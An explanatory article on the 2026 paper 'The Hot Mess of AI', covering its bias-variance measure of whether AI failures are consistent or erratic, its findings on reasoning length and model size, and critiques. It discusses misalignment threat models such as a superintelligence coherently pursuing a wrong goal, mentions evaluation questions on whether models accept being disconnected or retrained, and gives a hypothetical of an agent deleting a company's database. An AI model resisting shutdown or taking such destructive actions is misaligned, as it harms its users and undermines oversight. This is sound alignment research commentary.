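# "The Hot Mess of AI": a test of whether AI failures are consistent or erratic

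## What the paper asks and how it measures the answer

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can fail by competently pursuing a goal that nobody wanted it to have, or by making errors that serve no goal, as in an industrial accident. The stock example of the first is the paperclip maximiser. A company owner tells a very powerful machine to make as many paperclips as it can, and the machine overthrows governments and covers the Earth with factories to make more. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second with an AI that sets out to run a nuclear power plant, drifts off into reading French poetry, and lets the plant melt down.

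"The Hot Mess of AI" asks which kind of failure, consistent or erratic, people should expect more of as models become more capable and take on harder tasks. To measure this, Hägele and colleagues gave the same model the same task many times and checked how much of its error was the same each time.

Alexander Hägele and Aryo Pradipta Gema worked on the paper as fellows in the first Anthropic Fellows Program, a research scheme that the AI company ran in summer 2025. Their co-authors are Henry Sleight of the research organisation Constellation, and Ethan Perez and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein of Anthropic. They posted the paper on 30 January 2026 and presented it that year at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The models they tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, were near the frontier when they did the work.

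### The 2023 essay and its survey

The idea is older than the paper. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then a researcher at Google Brain, published an essay in March of that year about a familiar argument for existential risk. The argument is roughly that developers will build machines as intelligent as the smartest humans, and then far more intelligent ones. Those machines would be extremely effective at reaching whatever goal they have, so even a slightly wrong goal would lead to disaster.

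Sohl-Dickstein objected that the step about effectiveness assumes a superintelligent machine will also be "supercoherent", meaning that its behaviour will serve one consistent set of goals much more closely than that of any human or human institution. He saw little reason to believe this. Humans are apparently the smartest creatures around, and they constantly change their goals and sabotage themselves. When the language models of 2023 misbehaved, they did something ill-conceived that depended on the phrasing of the prompt or the random seed, and were almost never pursuing a clear rival goal. Acting only in pursuit of one objective is also a severe constraint on any system, and it ought to get harder to satisfy as the system gets more complex. He therefore proposed what he called the hot mess theory of intelligence, the idea that the smarter an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends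 to be.

To test it, he ran a survey. "Intelligent" and "coherent" have no agreed measures, but the argument under test relies on the same loose words, so he thought it fair to use people's own judgments of them. He recruited 14 people he knew who had or were working towards a PhD and had research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them chose 60 entities, made up of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One person both listed the organisms and ranked intelligence. He did not tell participants the hypothesis, and he shuffled the starting order.

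For intelligence, raters were to judge an entity's capability and ignore how well it uses its intelligence. For coherence, Sohl-Dickstein offered three versions of a single question: how well the entity's behaviour can be explained as trying to optimise "a single fixed utility function" (one unchanging score for outcomes), how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and to what degree the entity is *not* "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

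When he averaged the ranks, higher intelligence went with lower coherence among living creatures, among organisations and among machine learning models. The relationship differed between the three classes, though, and raters ranked machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures of the same judged intelligence.

Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment, suggestive at best. He reported that raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed wildly about coherence, which is the experiment's most awkward feature. He noted that the error bars were still smaller than the effect. That accounts for raters who vary at random around a common idea of coherence, but not for raters who had different ideas of it or all shared a misleading one.

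The raters may well have mistaken simplicity for coherence. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that crows may be just as coherent as sea anemones, and only look less so because people understand less of what crows do. Readers discussing *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* on the forum LessWrong took this further. One pointed out that the essay's chart places a thermostat in the supercoherent corner, although a thermostat only appears to pursue a goal in the narrow setting that suits it. Another imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree will not pull the lever however much it needs water, yet it seems more coherent than a rat because it is simpler to describe. If the raters were responding to simplicity, the survey only confirmed that smarter things are harder to describe.

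The organisations have a separate problem, which a commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* identified as a "collider", meaning a trade-off created by how the list was made. Whoever drew up the list presumably thought of notable organisations, and both intelligence and coherence help an organisation become notable. Suppose that half of all organisations are smart and half are coherent, with no connection between the two, and that an organisation needs at least one of these qualities to be notable. Then every notable organisation that is not smart is coherent, while only half of the smart ones are, so the list shows a trade-off that does not exist among organisations in general.

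Among the smaller complaints, one commenter found the trend weak among the humans alone and noticed that only two of the five intelligence raters had ranked the language model GPT-3 above an oak tree. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a summary and critique of the essay, adds that the correlation could break down at higher levels of intelligence, a possibility Sohl-Dickstein had also raised. Several critics thought the whole question irrelevant, since a powerful enough agent can do great harm without being especially coherent.

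The 2026 paper reuses the survey as evidence alongside its machine learning experiments. It inverts the coherence ranks and relabels them with the name of its new measure, although the raters had not judged errors or reruns. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique published soon afterwards, calls this reuse "unserious". That is harsh, but the survey does seem much more useful for explaining where the hypothesis came from than for supporting it.

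### Splitting error into bias and variance

In a footnote to the essay, Sohl-Dickstein restated his hypothesis in the statistical terms the paper uses: an AI's behaviour will have a *bias* away from what humans want, and also a *variance*, or unpredictability. Unlike "coherence", both can be computed. The usual story of misaligned superintelligence predicts that bias will dominate, while the hot mess theory predicts that variance will.

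Run a model many times on one task and average its answers. The squared distance from that average to the right answer is the squared bias; this is the consistent miss, and it has nothing to do with social prejudice. The average squared distance from the individual answers to their own average is the variance. The two add up to the model's mean squared error (textbooks include a third term for noise in the answer key, which the authors take to be zero), and the paper's measure is the share that variance contributes:

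$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance},\qquad \text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

A value of 0 means that every error is consistent, and 1 means that the errors come entirely from differences between runs. For a set of questions, the ratio is the average variance divided by the average error, so a question on which the model errs a lot counts for more than one it nearly always gets right. The first version of *The Hot Mess of AI* and the abstract in its conference listing call the ratio just "incoherence". The authors changed the name after critics complained that it suggested something broader.

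The ratio measures the mix of errors, not their number. Hägele and colleagues intended this because larger models make fewer errors of both kinds, and the team wanted to separate the type of error from the rate. But the results can be odd. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million, which hardly ever errs but has a ratio of almost 1. A broken model that produces the same output for every input has a ratio of 0.

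In the textbook version, the randomness comes from training. One imagines retraining the model many times, with the data in a different order, and asks how much the resulting models differ. For language models, "The Hot Mess of AI" instead reruns the same finished model, which can answer a question differently each time because it picks its words partly at random. On two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), the paper also varies the worked examples that precede the question in the prompt. It uses ten sets of examples with three runs each, which gives 30 answers per question. For the coding tasks and the safety questionnaires, it only reruns the model, 30 times. In a check on GPQA with o3-mini, the averages over all questions settled at around 30 runs, though the values for single questions may not.

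The choice suits the paper's question. Suppose a quirk of training leaves a model with a strange goal that it pursues on every run. Retraining might well have produced a different goal, so the textbook method would attribute part of the resulting error to variance. When the finished model is rerun instead, all of that error counts as bias, which is how someone worried about misaligned goals would want it counted. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between answers A and B on almost every run of a safety question about being disconnected, which doesn't indicate a settled preference.

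### A worked example

Multiple-choice answers are letters, which cannot be averaged. The simplest remedy is the *Brier score*, which treats an answer as a list of probabilities, one for each option, and takes the squared distance between that list and the list for the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is A, written as (1, 0, 0, 0), and the model gives one definite answer per run. If the model answers A, its list is also (1, 0, 0, 0). If it answers B, its list is (0, 1, 0, 0).

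If the model always answers B, the average answer is B. The squared distance from that average to the truth is 1 + 1 = 2, and the variance is zero.

If it answers A in nine runs out of ten and B in the other, the average is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0). The squared bias is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The nine A runs each lie at a squared distance of 0.02 from the average, and the one B run lies at 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62, so the variance is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18. Swapping the proportions swaps the distances:

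| Answers over ten runs | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A nine times, B once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| A once, B nine times | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.1 |

The last two rows have the same variance but differ in how often the model is right, and the ratio in each row equals the share of right answers. If the model is right with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the squared bias is 2(1 − *p*)² and the variance is 2*p*(1 − *p*). They add up to 2(1 − *p*), so the ratio of variance to that sum is *p*.

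For a set of such questions the pooled ratio becomes

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}$$

which is the average chance of success, with each question weighted by how often the model fails it. Put differently: pick one of the model's failures at random, run the same question again, and the ratio is the chance that the rerun succeeds. (For the three rows of the table together it is 0.09.) This is arithmetic from the definition and would hold for any model. It also holds for the paper's coding tasks, in which each unit test, a small automatic check on a piece of code, either passes or fails. There is only one way to fail a test, so the ratio for a single test is simply its pass rate.

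So for answers of this kind, "erratic" means roughly the same as "often right on another try". This is worth measuring, but it is quite different from the French poetry example.

With several wrong options, the ratio can rise slightly above *p*, because the model may also scatter its wrong answers. A model that is never right and spreads its answers evenly over three wrong options scores one third. Blind guessing among four options scores only 0.5. When the model gives definite answers, the Brier ratio gets close to 1 only if the model is nearly always right.

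### The other two versions

"The Hot Mess of AI" also scores error in two other ways. One is the *0/1 error*, which counts an answer as either right or wrong. Its bias on a question is 1 if the model's most common answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and its variance is the share of runs that give a different answer. Those differing answers raise the error when the most common answer is right, but can lower it when the most common answer is wrong. In the second row of the table, the one run that differs is a mistake, so the error is 0 + 0.1. In the third row, the one run that differs is the only correct answer, so the error is 1 − 0.1. Averaged over the two questions, the error is 0.5, the bias is 0.5 and the variance is 0.1. Because bias and variance do not add up to the error, variance cannot be treated as a share of it. The paper therefore reports 0/1 bias and variance separately and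 does not compute a pooled ratio from them.

The remaining version, which the paper mainly relies on for multiple choice, uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It penalises a model according to the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. The "average answer" is also computed differently, by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling the result, which amounts to a geometric mean. Because the logarithm of zero is infinite, "The Hot Mess of AI" first adds 10⁻¹² to every probability.

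For the three rows of the table, this version gives ratios of 0, almost exactly 1, and about 0.11, where the Brier score gave 0, 0.9 and 0.1. When each run gives one definite answer and there is a single wrong alternative, the KL ratio is near 1 for any question the model gets right more than half the time, and equals *p*/(1 − *p*) for any it gets right less than half the time. The ratio still rises with the chance of a right answer, but no longer equals it.

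The paper's main multiple-choice results for the frontier models do not follow these formulas exactly, because each model gave a probability for every option instead of a single letter. This format was meant to let models express doubt and so lower their ratio, and it does allow that. A model that assigns 25 per cent to each of four options on every run has no variance, so its ratio is 0, the same as for a model that answers B every time.

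## Do failures become more erratic as models reason and act for longer?

In Hägele and colleagues' tests, the longer a model reasoned or acted, the more erratic its failures were, meaning that a larger share of its error came from differences between runs. The team calls this "our most robust finding", and Sohl-Dickstein, replying to critics, called it "extremely robust". Even the critique *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* concedes that the original paper could honestly have reported this result. The cause is much less clear. Length might make failures more erratic, or models might run longer when they are already close to going wrong.

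### The tests

The models date from summer 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, the team grouped questions by the average number of tokens (word fragments) a model produced before answering, then computed error-incoherence for each group. Error-incoherence rose with length for every model, though more steeply for some. Bias and variance both rose, but variance rose faster. The pattern was much the same whether models chose a letter or gave probabilities.

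SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems in which an AI agent must edit a code base until certain unit tests pass. The team measured length by the number of actions the agent took. Error-incoherence again rose with length, with slopes that differed by model, and it also rose with the number of tokens. Unusually, o3-mini did badly overall but scored better on problems where it took more actions, apparently because it engaged with them more.

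Part of the SWE-bench trend may come from the scoring, which includes tests that already passed before the agent changed the code. If one of the 30 runs breaks such a test and the other 29 don't, the failure counts as almost entirely erratic. An agent that makes more edits has more chances to break one of these tests.

The safety questions are the human-written part of a collection called Model-Written Evals. They cover, for instance, whether a model would accept being disconnected or having its training objective changed. Each multiple-choice question has an answer labelled as safe, so the team could compute both bias and variance. Error-incoherence tended to rise with reasoning length here too, but these results are weaker evidence than those from GPQA or SWE-bench because they were noisier and the paper shows only the question sets with a noticeable trend.

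The team also removed the answer options and let the models reply freely. They used an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, and measured how widely the 30 replies scattered around their average. The scatter generally grew with reasoning length, with a few exceptions. But there is no correct list of numbers to compare the average with, so bias can't be measured and the ratio can't be computed. Some of the scatter may also come from replies that express the same view in different words.

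### Long questions are also hard questions

Accuracy fell as average reasoning length rose, so sorting questions by length also sorts them by difficulty. The rise in error-incoherence could therefore be caused by difficulty rather than length. GPQA's human difficulty labels hardly track reasoning length, but questions that draw long reasoning from one model tend to draw it from the others.

Hägele and colleagues compared shorter and longer runs on the same question, which kept difficulty equal. They split each model's runs at the median length on each GPQA question and at the median number of actions on each SWE-bench task. Accuracy barely differed between the halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one.

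Accuracy can stay the same even when the type of error changes a lot. Imagine a test of two questions, each with one tempting wrong answer. In its short runs, a model always gets the first question right and the second wrong. In its long runs, it gets each question right half the time. Accuracy is 50 per cent in both cases. But every failure in the short runs would recur on a rerun, so the Brier version of the ratio is 0, while a failure in the long runs has an even chance of disappearing, so the ratio is 0.5. On GPQA, the long runs presumably got some questions right that the short runs missed and missed some that the short runs got right, or else spread their wrong answers over more options.

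Each half contains only about 15 of the 30 runs per question, but the small sample should distort both halves about equally. The control seems good enough to rule out difficulty as the whole explanation.

### Is the result trivial?

A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* called the finding "trivially obvious". The commenter argued that models make more mistakes on harder tasks, but there is no reason to expect them to pursue wrong goals more often, so mistakes will make up a growing share of the error.

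A mistake that a model makes on every run counts as bias, not variance, whether or not any goal lies behind it, and bias did grow as models reasoned and acted for longer. Harder tasks bring more error, but that error can be either bias or variance. If models had mostly repeated the same wrong answer to each hard question, variance's share of the error would have fallen.

The Brier ratio for a question with a definite answer rises with the model's chance of answering correctly, so making a single question harder should lower its ratio. One group of questions can have lower accuracy and a higher ratio than another only if the model fails on it in a different way. Suppose a model always gets the same 95 of 100 easy questions right and always gets the other five wrong. Its accuracy is 95 per cent and its ratio is 0. If it answers each of 100 hard questions correctly 60 per cent of the time and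 gives the same wrong answer to that question the rest of the time, its accuracy is 60 per cent and its ratio is 0.6.

A faulty answer key could produce that pattern. If the key is wrong for a question, a model that always answers correctly appears to fail consistently. Models make few real errors on easy questions, so these cases could make up much of the total there. But a faulty key can't easily explain the median-split result, because the same questions appear in both halves.

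Hägele and colleagues did not test a mechanism, but they suggest that variance builds up over a long run unless something corrects it. That is plausible, and it still doesn't make the result inevitable, because bias can build up too. Suppose each of *n* steps adds a random error with variance σ², independent of the others, plus a steady drift *b* in one direction. After *n* steps the variance is *n*σ² and the squared bias is *n*²*b*², so

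$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{n\sigma^2}{n\sigma^2+n^2b^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+nb^2}$$

which *falls* as the run gets longer. A model with even a slight steady drift would become more consistent in its errors over time. The tested models went the other way, and one could not have known that in advance.

### A fact about the questions?

Another objection is harder to answer. For many questions, a short, plausible chain of reasoning may lead to only one or two of the options, while a long chain can be made to support any of them. Anyone who reasoned at length would then give more varied answers, and the result of the median split would reflect the questions rather than the models. Models agree on which questions need long reasoning, which fits this explanation fairly well.

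To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need to control the structure of the questions. One could write calculations of various lengths in which only one move is valid at each step, and compare them with problems of the same lengths that allow many plausible routes. If error-incoherence rose with length only on the problems with many routes, the questions would be responsible. The paper's synthetic task comes close to the first half of this design. In it, small models imitate an optimisation procedure with one right step at each point, and their error-incoherence rose as they went through the steps. But those models output strings of digits, which is very different from a chatbot reasoning about chemistry.

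If long real-world tasks also offer more plausible wrong endings than short ones, the forecast that failures on them will be erratic would survive this objection, but an explanation based on how models reason would not.

### Setting the length from outside

Another weakness of the median split is that the model determines how long each run lasts, so a run may be long because it has already gone badly.

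*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' values slant their answers, shows how a correlation with reasoning length can mislead. When Claude Opus 4.7 estimated quantities, longer reasoning went with less slanted answers on eight of nine questions. But the model's initial estimate could account for the whole correlation, because when that estimate fell on the "bad" side of a threshold, the model tended both to reason for longer and to end up with a less slanted answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the amount of reasoning from outside, for example through the effort setting that developers offer.

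Hägele and colleagues varied the reasoning budget on GPQA, using low, medium and high effort for the OpenAI models and budgets of roughly 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. Larger budgets raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long runs, and in the opposite direction. If extra reasoning by itself made errors erratic, larger budgets should have raised error-incoherence. The results therefore suggest that an unusually long run is largely a sign that the model is having trouble.

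It is unclear why larger reasoning budgets help, because the companies do not publish how the budgets work. The team guesses that a larger budget leaves more room to backtrack and correct errors. They looked for signs of this by counting how often the word "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's reasoning, relative to the length of the reasoning. This frequency had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU more frequent use of "Wait" went with *higher* error-incoherence, so the guess has little support so far.

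Token budgets also give only rough control over how long a model reasons. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave models short decision problems and recorded how many tokens they used. With ceilings of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 used on average 437, 575 and 620. GPT-5.1 used between 116 and 118 at all three, because the service that relayed the requests converted the ceiling into an effort level. GPQA questions presumably draw longer reasoning, but a budget experiment that doesn't report actual use can easily compare settings that hardly differ. Kraishan also found no reliable decline in the models' sensitivity to irrelevant features of the prompt as they reasoned for longer, so extra reasoning may also do little to reduce some consistent errors.

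In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) forced three small models to reason for longer on maths problems by repeatedly inserting the word "Wait" when the models would have stopped. In one setting, accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.3 per cent as average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 per cent at nearly 16,000. For the smallest model, they also measured the entropy of the answers, meaning how widely they spread across repeated attempts. Entropy rose as they forced more reasoning, steeply so past a certain point.

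So longer reasoning can make answers more scattered on a fixed set of questions. But these models had to continue past the point where they would normally have stopped, which may not resemble what happens when a model runs long without being forced to. A wider spread of answers also doesn't necessarily mean that a larger share of the error is erratic. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would assign each run a random length within the range the model naturally uses on that question, and then compute that share.

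### Agents that contradict themselves

Work on agents from 2026 only modestly supports the finding about length. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 SWE-bench tasks. A Llama model took fewer steps than Claude or Gemini but was the most variable of the four. Hägele's result compares longer and shorter runs of the *same* model, so this doesn't contradict it, but it does mean that a model that finishes sooner than another isn't necessarily steadier.

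Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. Their agents, built on eight models, faced this choice at each of 20 steps, over 84,540 runs. For the runs in which the agent gave in, the researchers checked whether its final reasoning contradicted itself by containing statements both for waiting and for eating. It did in 0.43 per cent of texts in the quarter with the fewest reasoning words (such as "because", "if" and "however") per hundred words, and in 1.89 per cent of texts in the quarter with the most.

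That is a fourfold difference between very small numbers. The rank correlation was 0.040, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and it is statistically significant only because the sample was so large. The study measured the density of reasoning words, not the length of the reasoning, although the paper's abstract uses the phrase "longer deliberation". A text that weighs both sides will also contain "but" and "however", so some of the correlation may come from the measure itself.

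In the same study, self-contradiction was more common among agents that gave in late (2.8 per cent) than among those that gave in early (0.8 per cent). Bogdanov and colleagues also tested extra deliberation by requiring some agents to question themselves before acting and leaving it optional for others. The requirement slightly raised the odds of giving in at a given step, by about 10 per cent. Still, contradiction within one run differs from disagreement between runs, since an agent could contradict itself in the same way every time.

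### Averaging several answers

The most reliable way to make errors less erratic is *ensembling*, or averaging several independent answers to the same question. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, averaging *E* answers divided the variance by *E* and did not change the bias.

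If a model has a squared bias of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5, its error is 1 and its error-incoherence is 0.5. Averaging eight answers reduces the variance to 0.5/8 = 0.0625 but leaves the squared bias at 0.5, so the error falls to 0.5625 and error-incoherence to 0.0625/0.5625, or about 0.11. With 32 answers, error-incoherence would be about 0.03. The error can't fall below 0.5 with any number of answers, because averaging doesn't remove the bias they share.

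Ghosal and colleagues applied the same idea. They divided a fixed budget of 16,000 tokens among several separate lines of reasoning and took a majority vote, which gave up to 22 per cent higher accuracy than using the whole budget on one long line.

Combining several attempts works well for exam questions and for code that can be tested in a disposable copy. It works much less well for an agent acting in the world. If an agent deletes a company's database in one run, it doesn't help that seven other runs would have left the database alone, because only one run happened and nobody can go back to try the rest. Several copies of the agent could vote before each action, using several times as much computation, but once they have acted, they must all continue from the result.

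## Do larger models fail more erratically?

Size has no consistent effect on how erratic a model's failures are. When Hägele and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the same family, the larger ones usually made less erratic errors on easy questions and sometimes made slightly more erratic errors on the hardest questions. The evidence on size is much weaker than the evidence on reasoning length, and critics objected to how the paper presented it.

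### Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3

The main comparison used the Qwen3 models, which share one design and have up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The team took 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject, and sorted them into equal-sized groups by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about them, as a stand-in for difficulty.

Larger models were more accurate, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the team calls this last trend noisy.

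The trends differ because the two parts of the error shrink at different rates. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group. Variance fell quickly on easy questions but slowly on hard ones, and in the hardest group it fell more slowly than bias. Suppose that for a model with *N* parameters, squared bias is *bN*<sup>−α</sup> and variance is *vN*<sup>−β</sup>. Then

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{1}{1+\frac{b}{v}N^{\beta-\alpha}}$$

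If bias shrinks faster than variance (α > β), the ratio approaches 1 as models grow, even though both kinds of error decrease. If variance shrinks faster, the ratio approaches 0.

When the two rates are close, a small measurement error can reverse the forecast. For example, if a model has a ratio of 0.5, a model ten times larger will have a ratio of 0.53 if α exceeds β by 0.05, or 0.47 if β exceeds α by the same amount. A noisy trend in the hardest group is therefore weak evidence about much larger models.

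The team found the same pattern when it repeated the Qwen3 analysis on GPQA. It also tested Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, which are not reasoning models, so the team prompted them to think step by step. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size in both families on GPQA, but only in Gemma 3 on MMLU.

The GPQA results for Gemma 3 and Llama 3 are harder to interpret because when a model gave no readable answer, the team scored it as if it had assigned equal probability to every option. A model that fails this way on every run has no variance, so its ratio is 0, while a model that fails this way only occasionally gains some variance. If small models fail this way more often than large ones, the scoring rule alone could create a trend with size.

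Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of every size had nearly the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, although the larger ones were more accurate.

This suggests a problem with how the team grouped the questions. The hardest group contains the questions that the largest model reasoned about longest, and long reasoning goes with a high ratio. Smaller models tended to reason at length about the same questions, but not always, so some of the questions they reasoned about longest fell into other groups. Sorting by the largest model's reasoning would therefore tend to raise its ratio in the hardest group and lower it in the easiest, relative to the smaller models, which is the pattern the team found. The effect may be small, but the rise it would need to explain is also small. The team could easily check for this effect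 by sorting the questions by the smallest model's reasoning length instead.

### Could rising accuracy explain the pattern?

Larger models are also more accurate. When a question has one tempting wrong answer, the Brier version of the ratio equals the chance of a right answer, so it rises with accuracy. If small models always miss a question and very large ones always get it right, models in between may get it right some of the time, and their failures on it will then look erratic.

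If a small model answers ten hard questions correctly 20 per cent of the time and a larger one answers them correctly 50 per cent of the time, the ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.5 simply because the larger model is better.

On easy questions, higher accuracy can have the opposite effect. Suppose a small model gets nine questions right 80 per cent of the time and always misses the tenth, perhaps because the answer key is wrong. Its ratio is 0.51. A larger model gets the nine right 98 per cent of the time but still always misses the tenth. Its ratio is only 0.15, because most of its errors now come from that one question.

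These invented cases reproduce the Qwen3 pattern without any change in how models fail on questions that are equally hard for them, but they don't prove that accuracy caused the pattern. With four options, a small model that guesses blindly already has a ratio of 0.5, so getting better at hard questions need not raise the ratio. The GPQA result also counts against a simple link between accuracy and the ratio, because larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at a given reasoning length without having a higher ratio. Still, a rising ratio on hard questions may often mean only that larger models have started to solve questions that smaller ones never could.

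### Models trained to imitate an optimiser

The clearest rise with size came from a synthetic task. Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether a model learns the right objective before or after it learns to pursue an objective reliably. They chose a function with a single lowest point, *b*, in four dimensions:

$$f(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{T}A(x-b)$$

The matrix *A* sets the shape of the function. Its condition number was 50, so the function curves 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another, like a long, narrow valley.

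From each of 20,000 random starting points, a hand-written program took 4,096 steps of fixed length, each in the steepest downhill direction. The team wrote the positions and steps as strings of digits, then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next step from the current position. The models had about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

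During training, the models saw only positions from the program's own paths. In the test, each model ran for 2,048 steps on its own output, so a mistake at one step changed the starting position for the next. Error-incoherence rose during the run at every size. It levelled off lower for the smallest models because they eventually lost the path and stalled, which reduced their variance. Larger models followed the correct path for longer, and increasing size reduced bias much faster than variance. The team concluded that models learn the objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

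But this variance comes from using 4,096 different starting points, whereas the paper usually measures variance by rerunning one task. The usual method would give a ratio of 0 for every model here, because the experiment used greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most probable next digit. Two runs from the same starting point should be identical.

That matters because a consistent mistake can then count as variance. Suppose the lowest point is at 0 and a model always stops 0.1 short of it. Runs from opposite sides finish at −0.1 and +0.1, which average to 0. If bias is the distance from the average endpoint to the lowest point, as the paper's description suggests, this model has no bias and a ratio of 1, although it makes the same mistake every time. The result shows that larger models' endpoints were centred more closely on the target, but not that their behaviour was more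 erratic.

### The dispute over the abstract

The paper's abstract says that the effect of size depends on the experiment, but adds that "in several settings, larger, more capable models are more incoherent than smaller models". In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM called this technically true but selective. In most comparisons, error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew. RobertM counted the synthetic task and Gemma 3's results on MMLU and GPQA as the main exceptions, and thought the rises for Qwen3 looked like noise. Even for Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest.

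David Johnston, commenting on the critique, said the relationship was unclear, not mostly downward. Claude Sonnet 4 had a lower ratio than o3-mini and o4-mini on some tasks and a higher one on others, and on one set of safety questions Claude Opus 4 had a higher ratio than Sonnet 4. Johnston also found it odd to call the hardest group an "exception" when it was the end of a steady trend across the groups. RobertM corrected an earlier claim that larger models did better on this measure in "almost every experiment", accepting that it had been sloppy, but still thought the abstract was slanted.

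Johnston makes a good point about the hardest group. If the slope shifts steadily from falling to rising as questions get harder, that group is the one to use for forecasting performance on harder tasks. But the way the team sorted the questions could also produce such a shift. The comparisons between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are weak evidence about the effect of size, because the companies don't publish model sizes and the models differ in many other ways.

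Sohl-Dickstein replied to the critics that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments. He said that two of the three settings in the paper's summary of the size results showed a robust rise in erratic failure with intelligence, and only Qwen3 was mixed. Those two were the 2023 survey, which recorded people's opinions, and the synthetic task, which measured the spread across starting points. Only the Qwen3 experiment measured how a model's answers varied when it repeated the same task, so it should count for far more than the other two.

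He also drew a more modest conclusion, that greater intelligence does not consistently lower the ratio on a fixed task. The evidence supports that conclusion but not a general claim that larger models fail more erratically.

The critics also disagreed about what the synthetic task shows. RobertM argued that a small model's bias there comes from a lack of ability, whereas misalignment concerns what a model is inclined to do. On this view, a model that gets stuck halfway down the valley does not have the wrong target. Johnston answered that the faster fall in bias was still some evidence that models learn the right target first, though how strong that evidence was remained an open question.

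RobertM seems right about the small models. Every example in their training data led to the same lowest point, so the models had no other goal to learn. The experiment can show how well a model pursues that goal, but not which goal it would learn if two fit its training data equally well.

### Are more accurate agents more consistent?

In 2026, studies of agents measured how much behaviour varied between runs, whether or not the runs succeeded. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, four models each answered 200 questions ten times by finding and combining facts from several passages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate, at 81.5 per cent, and the most consistent, averaging 2.3 different action sequences per ten runs. GPT-5 was close behind on both. Llama 3.1 70B was the least consistent, averaging 4.2 sequences, yet it was slightly more accurate than Gemini 3 Pro.

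In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office-style tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each task ten times. Models succeeded 90.2 per cent of the time on tasks where they used their tools in much the same order on every run, compared with 61.2 per cent where the order varied more. But larger models weren't more consistent than their smaller versions. On a scale where 1 means the same order every time, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.92 and GPT-4.1 0.91, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.90 and GPT-4o 0.87. These differences are well within the margins of error.

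In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. Across these studies, consistency tends to rise with accuracy, but not reliably with size.

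None of this contradicts a rise in error-incoherence, because total consistency and the share of error that is erratic can move in opposite directions. For a task that an agent completes with probability *p*, Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as (2*p* − 1)². It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If there is only one way to fail, error-incoherence is simply *p*:

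| Chance of success on each task | Outcome consistency | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.9 |

An agent whose success rate rises from 50 to 90 per cent becomes much more consistent overall, because it now usually succeeds. But its remaining failures are more erratic, because it would probably succeed if it tried the same task again.

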